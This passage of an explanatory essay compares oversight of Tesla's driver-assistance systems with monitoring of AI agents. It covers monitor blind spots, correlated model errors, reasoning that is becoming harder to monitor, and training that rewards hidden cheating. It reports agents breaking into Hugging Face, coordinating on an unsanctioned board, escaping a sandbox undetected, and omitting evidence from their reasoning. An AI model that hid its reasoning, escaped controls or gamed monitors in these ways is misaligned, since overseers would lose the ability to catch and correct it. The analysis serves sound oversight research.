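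Driverless robotaxis operate at Level 4, and their companies employ remote staff who usually advise the cars rather than steer them. When a lane is blocked, for example, the car sends camera images and a question to an assistant, who tells it what is happening or suggests a route. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, says its car stays in control throughout and can reject the suggestion. In 2023 the head of Cruise, a competitor that has since closed its robotaxi service, said its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time.

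Remote assistance suits problems that the car can detect and that leave time to get help. It cannot prevent a collision that is one second away, and a car that has misread the speed limit will not request help because it has not detected a problem. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of car safety, describes a petition that alleges this second kind of error and asks the agency to investigate Tesla robotaxis for speeding past schools. The evidence so far is a handful of reports, mostly videos on social media, and none involves a crash.

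### How a car checks that its driver is paying attention

At Level 2, the car also monitors the driver who supervises it. The older method uses a sensor in the steering column that detects the slight force of the driver's hands on the wheel. InsideEVs reports that an orange jammed into the wheel could imitate that force in older Teslas. The sensor also can't detect whether a driver holding the wheel is looking at a phone.

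A camera facing the driver can track the head and eyes instead, so it can detect when someone looks away or falls asleep. If the driver seems inattentive, the car usually shows a message, then sounds an alarm, and may then slow down or switch the assistance off. Cameras can miss inattention too. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a congressman asked in a letter whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera covered, or with drivers who wear sunglasses or hats to defeat it. He cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos do not show how common this is, but if they are genuine, the monitoring failed in each case.

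Even a perfect eye-tracker would measure only where the driver is looking. A driver can stare at the road while thinking about something else, and the camera recording would look much the same.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, published its first ratings of safeguards for partial automation in March 2024. It wanted systems to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate warnings quickly and slow the car if the driver did not respond. Of 14 systems, it rated none "good", one "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor". Both Tesla systems were rated "poor", though the institute tested versions from before Tesla changed its warnings.

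### What investigators found about Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle in front. According to *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It excluded 489 of them because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead. In 145, it left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

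For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), it would have been visible for five seconds or more in 59 crashes, including 19 with at least ten seconds, and for under two seconds in only eight. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's reactions, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

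The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes 11 crashes from an earlier stage of the federal Autopilot investigation. The drivers had satisfied the car's attention monitor. All 11 had their hands on the wheel, and nine of the cars gave no attention warning until the final minute before the crash. Yet none of the drivers took evasive action in the last two to five seconds.

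The 82% does not measure how often drivers miss Autopilot's errors, because a crash enters the files only after both the system and the driver have failed. The files would look much the same whether drivers normally correct half of Autopilot's errors or 99.9% of them. NHTSA could not establish a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla mostly receives data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

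NHTSA's comparison with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems is better evidence that the design was at fault. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak attention checks with a system that would operate in many situations. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off, which discouraged people from taking part in the driving. Other systems let the driver steer and then resumed helping. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the car too much.

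It could also leave drivers unsure whether they or the car was steering. In 55 of the crashes that investigators studied in detail, the driver had apparently cancelled the automatic steering without noticing, while the car kept controlling its speed. Forty-three of these crashes happened less than five seconds later.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and make it clearer when Autopilot was on. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the changes worked.

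### How long does it take to take over?

Researchers measure takeover time in driving simulators. The car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game. An alarm then sounds, and the researchers time how long the participant takes to brake or steer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. People were slower if they were holding a phone or another device, and faster when the situation was urgent.

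At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 83 metres in 2.7 seconds. Takeover times also vary widely around that average. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers under no time pressure took from about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. A Level 3 system has to allow for slow drivers, so United Nations rules for such cars normally require at least 10 seconds between the request to take over and the start of an automatic stop.

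A driver who touches the controls after 2.7 seconds may not yet understand what is happening. More importantly, all these times are measured from an alarm. In many of the Autopilot crashes the car had not recognised the hazard, so the driver had to notice it unprompted. Five seconds is ample for a driver who is already watching the road but may not help one who is waiting for an alarm.

### The Uber test car

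In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself with a paid safety operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly changed how it classified her and never correctly predicted her path.

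The operator had been looking at a phone until about a second before the crash. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

It also blamed Uber's supervision of its operators. A few months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings, so nobody dealt with phone use before it led to a death. Training and paying the operators had not solved the problem of inattention.

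### Full Self-Driving and the state of the investigations in late 2026

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes and responds to traffic lights. It relies on cameras alone, so glare, fog or dust can impair its view. Software in the car is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. In the crashes covered by NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software gave a warning only immediately before impact or not at all. The car had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

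The warning matters because drivers can see fog or glare but not how badly it affects the cameras. Tesla estimated that an improved version of the warning might have affected three of the nine incidents NHTSA had identified. Tesla began developing the improved version in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier.

A second investigation, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers every Tesla equipped with the system. TribLive reports that when it opened, NHTSA had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, the car ran a red light and crashed. Errors like this are difficult to supervise because a driver cannot tell that the car will ignore a red light until it should already have begun to brake. In December, NHTSA sent Tesla questions in *Information Request ID PE25012-01*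 (2025).

The table also uses information from KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* and Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

| Subject | Teslas covered | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's attention checks | 2.0 million | Closed in April 2024 after the recall, with a follow-up on whether the remedy works |
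| FSD in poor visibility | 3.2 million | Moved to a more advanced stage in March 2026 |
| Traffic violations by FSD | 2.9 million | Opened in October 2025 |
| Unexpected braking | 695,000 | Closed in July 2026, because NHTSA saw little demonstrated hazard |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | Petition opened in October 2026 |

NHTSA also sends special teams to investigate individual crashes. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reports that one team is examining a June 2026 crash in which a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) counts nearly 50 such investigations of Teslas with driver assistance since 2016. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) described three more deadly crashes in federal records. A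 report that the system was on does not establish that it caused the crash, and redactions in the records make the cause hard for outsiders to judge.

In the United States, investigations and recalls have so far brought about most of the changes in how drivers supervise these systems. In the European Union, the General Safety Regulation requires every new car from July 2026 to be able to warn a distracted driver. Drivers may need such warnings whatever the brand of car. According to a Claims Journal headline, the US accident board said in April 2026 that hands-free driving systems do not improve safety.

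### Why the two records differ

| | Breast screening with AI | Level 2 driving |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | As long as the radiologist needs, plus a conference for doubtful cases | Under five seconds in 50 of the 109 Autopilot crashes with timings |
| How often the person has something to correct | Disagreements with the AI in about 4% of PRAIM examinations | Serious errors are rare for any one driver |
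| Feedback | Test results, then cancer registries | Crash reports with large gaps, and little record of near misses |
| The person's job | Reads every image | Watches the car drive |

A radiologist who is unsure can look again, compare the image with an older one or ask a colleague, while a driver has to decide alone before the car reaches the possible hazard.

Radiologists also get regular practice at disagreeing with the AI. Drivers, however, rarely experience a relevant crash. NHTSA counted 467 among about two million cars, or one for every 4,350 cars. Even if the true number were ten times higher, most owners would never have experienced one, and every uneventful trip gives a driver another reason to relax.

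Breast screening programmes learn about both false alarms and missed cancers. If a radiologist calls back a healthy woman, further tests usually show within weeks that she doesn't have cancer. If screening misses a cancer, a registry may record it later, and researchers can then compare the number of missed cancers with the number in a control group. A driver who brakes rarely finds out whether it was necessary. Car companies receive some data from their fleets, but Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes consistently.

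Because the two fields differ in all these ways at once, their records cannot show which difference matters most. The evidence on attention gives some reason to suspect that it is the division of work. In PRAIM, the radiologist had to form a judgement before the AI raised an alert, so a radiologist who ignored the software would still have done a normal reading. The closest equivalent in a car is automatic emergency braking, where the person drives and the software steps in when a collision is close. With Autopilot, by contrast, the software does the continuous work and the person has to stay ready for an error that may not come for years.

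## Why do monitors miss things?

Software monitors don't lose attention out of boredom, as many Autopilot drivers did, but they still miss errors for several reasons that need different remedies. For example, a better model won't catch errors in a transcript it never receives. Nor will providing the complete transcript help if the monitor would have made the same mistake as the agent.

### Activity outside the monitor's reach

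A monitor's recall usually describes only the activity it examines. Suppose a monitor covers 99% of a company's agent activity and catches 90% of the harmful actions there. If half of all harmful actions happen in the remaining 1%, the monitor catches only 45% of the total.

Harm can concentrate in unmonitored work because the work that is hardest to connect to a monitor is often unusual in other ways. For example, OpenAI had no reasoning monitor on its security tests when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

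Gaps in monitoring matter less if other records survive. Rein (2026) points out in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning, logs and other records. In one OpenAI case that Rein cites, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Known incidents may overstate how often agents leave evidence, because nobody can list the incidents that left none.

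Logs also help only if the agent can't alter them. Rein recommends treating the software that records and displays an agent's work as critical to security. The transcripts should count as untrusted, because a misbehaving agent may have written them to mislead the reader.

### Missing context

Many actions are harmful only because nobody authorised them, and the transcript may not show whether anyone did. If a manager approved a deletion over the phone, even a perfect monitor reading only the transcript could not tell that it was authorised. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging consent, and checks on coding agents improved greatly when researchers added the user's limits to the request. Access to more records can also help, but it exposes the monitor to more planted instructions.

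Context is also missing when a monitor judges each step alone. Suppose one session in 500 is harmful, and each of its 20 steps is 1.5 times as likely to occur in a harmful session as in a harmless one. One such step raises the odds of harm only to about 1 in 333, which would not justify an alarm. If the steps are independent pieces of evidence, all 20 together multiply the odds by

1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,325,

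which gives an 87% probability of harm. A monitor that reads the whole session could therefore catch what 20 separate checks would miss.

Real steps are rarely independent, so the true gain is smaller. Reading whole sessions also takes a lot of resources, and a single session may not be enough. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that used the unsanctioned message board divided work among themselves, so a monitor reading one agent's transcript would have seen only part of the plan.

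### When the watched system or its users change

Developers tune a monitor on the systems they have, so it can miss harmful behaviour by later ones. In METR's tests, one monitor flagged runs that scored at least 0.12, a threshold chosen from one agent's innocent runs. Suppose a new agent writes more briefly, which halves the monitor's scores for all its runs. A harmful run that would have scored 0.20 now scores 0.10 and is not flagged. The monitor is unchanged but raises fewer alarms, which developers could mistake for better behaviour.

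Users may also start giving agents longer jobs than the monitor's developers expected, or looking for the monitor's weaknesses. People who try to get past monitors have often succeeded, so a miss rate measured on ordinary errors is a poor guide to how often a monitor will miss determined attackers.

The usual remedy is to retest and retune the monitor with every new model, but that works only if the new model still produces the kind of evidence the monitor uses. In *Loss of Oversight* (AISI, May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues argue that much of this evidence depends on features of today's systems that may not last. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, academia and non-profit organisations, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade.

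Changes in how agents store memories could make them harder to monitor. Today's agents mostly keep notes and communicate with other systems in text, which monitors can read. Future agents might store memories as lists of numbers instead. They might also keep changing their own weights between sessions, so the model in use would differ from the one developers tested.

The May report is based largely on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed on several points, including whether developers will adopt designs that reason without text. Taylor, its lead author, is fairly positive about the present situation, writing in a personal capacity that people can usually catch models that deliberately do bad things. Problems a model is unaware of, such as some hidden backdoors, are usually much harder to find.

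### Too many alarms

Each false alarm takes up attention that reviewers need for real ones. A team with too many alarms can read them less carefully or raise the monitor's threshold, and either choice lets more harm through.

A monitor with a *d*′ of 3 is good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. If its scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, it flags 75% of harmful actions at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cutting that rate to 0.1% removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but the monitor then flags only 46% of harmful actions. Reviewers will catch more harmful actions overall only if having fewer alarms to check makes them more than 1.6 times as likely to recognise the harmful ones they see.

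A second model can sort the alarms before people read them. OpenAI and Anthropic do this to keep the number of alarms people review manageable. How much harm the second model misses depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. The benefit of adding any second monitor depends on the same thing.

### Models that fail on the same cases

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same attack only 1% of the time. More generally, if each has a miss rate *m*, the share that both miss is

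*m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*),

where *φ* is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With a correlation of 0.4, the two monitors together miss 4.6% of attacks. The second monitor still helps, but much less than its own 90% recall suggests.

Language models are likely to make similar mistakes because developers train them on much of the same public text with similar methods, and because some cases are hard for any model. Three studies measured how much their mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *Decision Models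 vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared how language models and Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities instead of text, graded essays, chatbot replies and other writing.

| Measurement | Expected if errors were unrelated | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Two wrong models choose the same wrong answer, 71 models (Kim and colleagues) | 33% | 60% |
| The same, 349 models and more answer options (Kim and colleagues) | 13% | 42% |
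| A language model repeats one of Jev's most confident errors (Rao and Callison-Burch) | 50% | 96% |
| The majority of nine judges is right (Kohli) | 94% | 72% |

The first two comparisons probably overstate the problem, because the expected figures assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen. If an answer key is wrong, good models will also agree on correct answers that are marked wrong. Jev and the language models mostly graded more harshly than the human raters, so some of their shared errors may reflect a different marking standard.

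Using models from different companies reduces shared errors only a little. Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

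Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The panel was barely more accurate than its best member on one set of sentences (72.0% against 71.8%) and clearly less accurate on another (77.7% against 84.2%).

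In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors, so consulting three models is little better than consulting one.

Sending doubtful cases from a cheap model to a better one also helps less when the models make the same errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch combined models this way, they saved money but never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when they chose the thresholds using the correct answers.

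#### Sharing errors with the system under review

A monitor can also share errors with the system it watches. If both believe that a command is harmless, the agent will run it and the monitor will approve it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this kind of similarity after removing the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

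similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they are right or wrong together on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes each model's confidence into account.

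In one study, nine models marked answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

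Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable, even when the models came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The models are now old, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect on agent monitoring is uncertain. The result matters most for honest mistakes, because a monitor may readily recognise deliberate cheating as wrong.

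### The case for the strongest monitor

*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested whether a panel of varied monitors works better than one strong model, as these findings might suggest. The study used 24 models with public weights to look for deliberate backdoors in short programs. Each model's score measured how well it ranked backdoored programs above honest ones when it could raise few false alarms. A random ranking would score 0.05 and a perfect one 1. The models scored between 0.028 and 0.803.

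Better monitors agreed more often with the others. A harmless explanation is that two good monitors both find the real backdoors, while two poor ones make different mistakes. A team that chooses monitors because they disagree may therefore end up with bad ones. No method that used correlation to choose a panel did better on new cases than picking the single best monitor. Combining monitors from different model families brought no measurable benefit either.

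An earlier study seems to show the opposite. Jha, Koran and colleagues (2026) built monitors from a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and found that 94.6% of varied panels of five beat a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. But the varied panels did not consistently beat GPT-5.1, a much stronger model. The two studies are compatible if variety helps most when the available monitors are weak.

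The evidence favours buying a strong monitor, if a developer can afford one, before adding weaker ones. In METR's tests, more capable models also caught more hidden side tasks. But the largest model is not always the strongest monitor. The largest in Jha's pool scored only 0.166, so developers have to measure monitoring skill directly.

The main objection is that the best monitor may be a copy of the agent, and the copy might protect the agent. Jha's study can't settle this, because its monitors had no reason to hide the backdoors and were all much weaker than the model that wrote the main set. The study also tested only single programs, and nobody knows whether the result holds for long agent sessions. A different kind of evidence may add more than another model reading the same text, which is a reason to combine a probe with a classifier, as Anthropic does.

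### Reasoning text is becoming weaker evidence

Monitoring an agent by reading its reasoning works best when the agent cannot do the task without writing that reasoning down. As models learn to do more tasks without written steps, monitors may have no reasoning to read for those tasks.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the tests had solved problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

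The minutes are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model took, and results in mathematics may not apply to other work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* supports the general scale with a separate test on more varied tasks, giving an estimate of probably 15 to 40 minutes and a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The same researchers had earlier predicted that the figure would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

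AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models omit content in ordinary use, without being told to.

Monitors that examine only actions are an imperfect fallback. In AISI's sandbox test, the newest model, code-named DERWENT, escaped without an alarm in 32% of its attempts, less often than Claude Mythos 5.2 but more often than earlier models. The monitor caught nearly every case where escape required the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it has found no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

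Developers report the same decline. In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. According to The Stack, it later found that its model Astra often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs, and more often wrote almost nothing. OpenAI was confident that changes to the model's architecture had not caused this, and linked it to Astra's ability to do tasks without writing out the steps. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, 凤凰网科技 reports.

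OpenAI thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and it has found no sign of the model hiding a second meaning in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Better behaviour would reduce the harm from weaker monitoring. But if the tests of behaviour rely partly on reasoning text, less informative text could make Astra look better behaved than it is.

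The gap matters most when an agent's actions look normal and only its reasons are wrong. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Reading activations doesn't require written reasoning, and companies already use simple probes to do it. Taylor considers these methods promising, but not yet mature enough to make up for what other monitors are losing.

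Competition could speed up the decline, because a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may have to give up some performance. According to TNW (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among about forty researchers who in July 2025 called this kind of monitoring fragile. In September 2026, during a public dispute about Astra, Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability".

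### When a model recognises a test

Developers usually estimate a monitor's miss rate in tests, but the estimate may not apply to real use if the monitored model behaves differently there. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

In 96% of runs, the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. It was in fact being tested, and considering this does not mean that it changed its behaviour. It would be more useful to compare how the model behaves when it does and doesn't raise the possibility, and to measure how often it does so in real use.

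Some evidence suggests that monitoring changes what agents write down. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching. A monitor tested on agents that don't know about it may therefore do worse once they find out. Telling agents about the monitor could also help if they behave better when they expect to be watched, so developers need to measure both the behaviour and the evidence it leaves.

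### Training a model against its monitor

Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating in training can teach it to hide the cheating rather than stop, because training then rewards any behaviour that gets a low score from the monitor.

Suppose an agent can solve 30% of its tasks honestly but can pass all of them by cheating. It earns 1 point for each pass and loses 1 point for each flag. The monitor flags 90% of the cheating the agent writes about in its reasoning and 20% of the cheating it doesn't mention there.

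| What the agent does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cheats and leaves it out | 1 | 0.8 |

An agent gains nothing by hiding its cheating unless flagged cheating is penalized. Once it is, hidden cheating earns the most reward. Training strengthens whatever earns more, so it pushes the agent towards hidden cheating without the agent having to plan it. The share of runs flagged falls from 90% to 20%, and anyone who watches only the alarms will think the problem is nearly solved.

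In this example, the penalty makes honest work the best choice once the monitor flags more than 70% of the hidden cheating. But training can produce many kinds of cheating, and the monitor has to flag more than 70% of each kind.

Guan and colleagues warn that monitorability may be fragile when developers change how they train models. A developer may reduce it even without training against a monitor. Longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, and rewarding short answers to save money may also shorten the reasoning.

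The safest response is to keep the monitor's verdicts out of the reward and use them to find faults in the training tasks, such as a test that is easy to cheat. If developers discard every version of a model that the monitor flags, they still favour versions whose cheating it misses, though choosing among a few versions does this far less than millions of training updates would. If half of the candidate versions cheat, and the monitor detects 80% of those and wrongly rejects none, the share of cheating versions falls to about one in six among those that pass. Running the same monitor again is unlikely to find the remaining ones, because it has already missed them.

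## How should supervision be designed?

Every monitor misses some harm, and people catch only part of what monitors pass to them. A designer therefore has to decide which cases deserve a person's attention. That attention is the hardest part of supervision to expand. A company can buy more computing power to run a second monitor, but an engineer who spends the morning approving file edits can't use that time to examine a change to the payment system.

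### When a case is worth a person's time

Write *p* for the probability that an action is harmful, *L* for the loss it would then cause, *r* for the chance that a reviewer catches it, and *c* for the cost of the review. A review prevents an average loss of *pLr*, so the action should go to a person when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*.

The lowest probability of harm that justifies a review is therefore *c* / (*L* × *r*). Suppose a harmful action would cost $100,000 and a review costs $5. If reviewers catch half of the harm, the threshold is 1 in 10,000. If they catch 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the threshold is about 1 in 2,700, nearly four times as high.

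By this rule, an organisation whose reviewers miss dangerous actions should send them fewer cases, and only the more dangerous ones, until their catch rate rises. If reviewers can't judge an action at all, perhaps because the prompt shows only the name of a script, *r* is close to zero and asking them is pointless. The system should then block the action or show the reviewers more information.

Decisions about supervision should consider the size of the possible harm as well as its probability. Suppose each review costs $5 and reviewers catch half of the harm. A file edit with a one-in-ten chance of causing $20 of repair work doesn't merit review, which would save only $1 on average. A database command with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss does, because review would save $50 on average. If the chance of that loss were one in ten, the average loss would still be $5,000 after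 review, so refusing the command would be cheaper unless the work was worth more than that.

The rule leaves out the cost of needless rejections. If reviewers reject 3% of harmless actions and each rejection wastes $50 of somebody's time, a review costs about $6.50 in total. The rule also treats *r* as fixed, although reviewers catch less as they tire, so each extra case makes the other reviews slightly worse. Nobody can estimate a one-in-10,000 chance for a single command, but designers can use the rule to rank kinds of action by how much harm a minute of review prevents.

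### What a second check adds

If one check misses a share *m* of harmful actions, and a second catches a share *s* of those misses, the two together miss

*m* × (1 − *s*).

Two checks that each miss 10% will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 8% if the second catches only a fifth of what the first misses. The second check has 90% recall when tested alone in both cases.

The value of a second check therefore depends on how much it catches of what the first one misses, not on its overall recall. A check that catches only half of all harm would still bring the combined miss rate down to 5% if it caught half of the first one's misses. Because models tend to share mistakes, a good second check often examines different material, as Claude Code's probe and classifier do. An attacker has to get planted instructions past the probe and then make the agent issue a command that the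 classifier accepts. Anthropic makes a similar case for combining checks on actions with monitors that read reasoning. The check on actions can stop a harmful command from an agent that hides its motive, and the reasoning monitor can catch a bad motive behind ordinary-looking commands.

A sandbox is even more different because it limits the damage an agent can do without judging the agent's intentions, so it can't make the same mistake about them as a model.

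Extra checks also add false alarms. If two checks can each block an action, and each wrongly flags a different 1% of harmless actions, together they block 2% of them.

### When to block, and what to do if the check fails

Reversible mistakes do less harm, so a later review may be enough to catch them, as with most of Claude Code's edits inside the project folder. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, because two actions of the same type can carry very different risks. Deleting a file, for example, is much more serious if there is no backup. Reversible actions still need some review, because someone has to notice a mistake before other work depends on it.

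Designers also have to decide what happens when a monitor returns no verdict. The system can let the action run, stop it or ask a person. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies an action if the server reviewing it returns no verdict, and it can end the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row. But if the classifier is unavailable to review a helper agent's finished task, the main agent still receives the helper's report, with a note to verify the work first. Withholding the report would not undo the helper's actions, which have already taken effect.

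If the system asked a person whenever the monitor was down, people would receive everything the monitor normally clears. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, that would have meant 720 requests instead of 3.

Asking a person only when the monitor is unsure misses the mistakes it makes with confidence. Yan built a prototype in which a language model sorts an agent's tools into categories that the user can forbid. In a simulation, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools in forbidden categories. Sending low-confidence cases to the user cut that to 11%, but raised the share of permitted tools that were interrupted from 4% to 7%. The model was confident in most of its mistakes, so those cases weren't sent to the user.

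### How Meta chooses which code changes people review

Meta has applied this kind of reasoning to code review on a large scale. In one year, the average size of a change submitted by a developer roughly doubled and the number of changes per developer rose 51%, mostly because of coding agents. The share of changes that got a review within 24 hours fell. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the company's response, a system called RADAR that approves low-risk changes and sends the rest to people. A typical change written by AI goes through four steps:

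1. RADAR checks where the change came from. Many come from standard prompts for one type of job, such as removing unused code. Each prompt needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reversals and few rejections by people.
2. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial-reporting law.
3. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. Only the safest 20% of changes qualify, or the safest 50% if the prompt has an especially good record.
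4. A language model reads the code. It must classify every edit as a safe type, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person.

An approved change takes effect after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. Meta also limits how many changes each prompt can make in a day. The 60-day record is an example of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many tasks instead of judging one output at a time.

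Changes written by people must meet a stricter threshold, and by default only the safest 5% qualify. If a change qualifies, its author can release it immediately and a colleague reviews it later. Changes that also meet a tighter set of criteria can skip the later review.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. Engineers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. The median time that changes spent in review was 35% lower than with human reviewers. (The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which is impossible as written.)

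Much of the fiftyfold difference may arise because RADAR selects the safest changes for its own review. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause 40% of the incidents, so the incident rate would be 13.5 times as high among flagged changes as among the rest. That gap would appear even if RADAR's reviews caught nothing.

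Human reviewers might have done no better on the same changes. Domain experts examined the incidents, and a footnote suggests they concluded that a human reviewer would have missed all of them. If so, *r* was close to zero for those changes, and sending them to people would have wasted time. But the company made these judgements internally and in hindsight.

Of the terms in the escalation rule, RADAR estimates *p* and uses its exclusions to allow for *L*, but it does not estimate *r*. A moderately risky change whose faults are easy to see may deserve a reviewer more than a riskier one whose faults appear only in live use. The thresholds are also relative, so if agents began to write worse code and Meta recalculated the ranking, the safest half would still qualify despite being less safe than before. Meta raised one threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50% and reports that safety outcomes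 stayed stable, but other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

### Fewer decisions, with better evidence

Supervisors need to receive cases in a form they can judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that products show the most information when they ask about file edits and plans. Prompts about single commands, the most common kind, typically show one line of raw code. The paper also says that screening by estimated risk is the only approach that claims both low fatigue and high security, but that it is still confined to research. RADAR is a counterexample, at least in code review.

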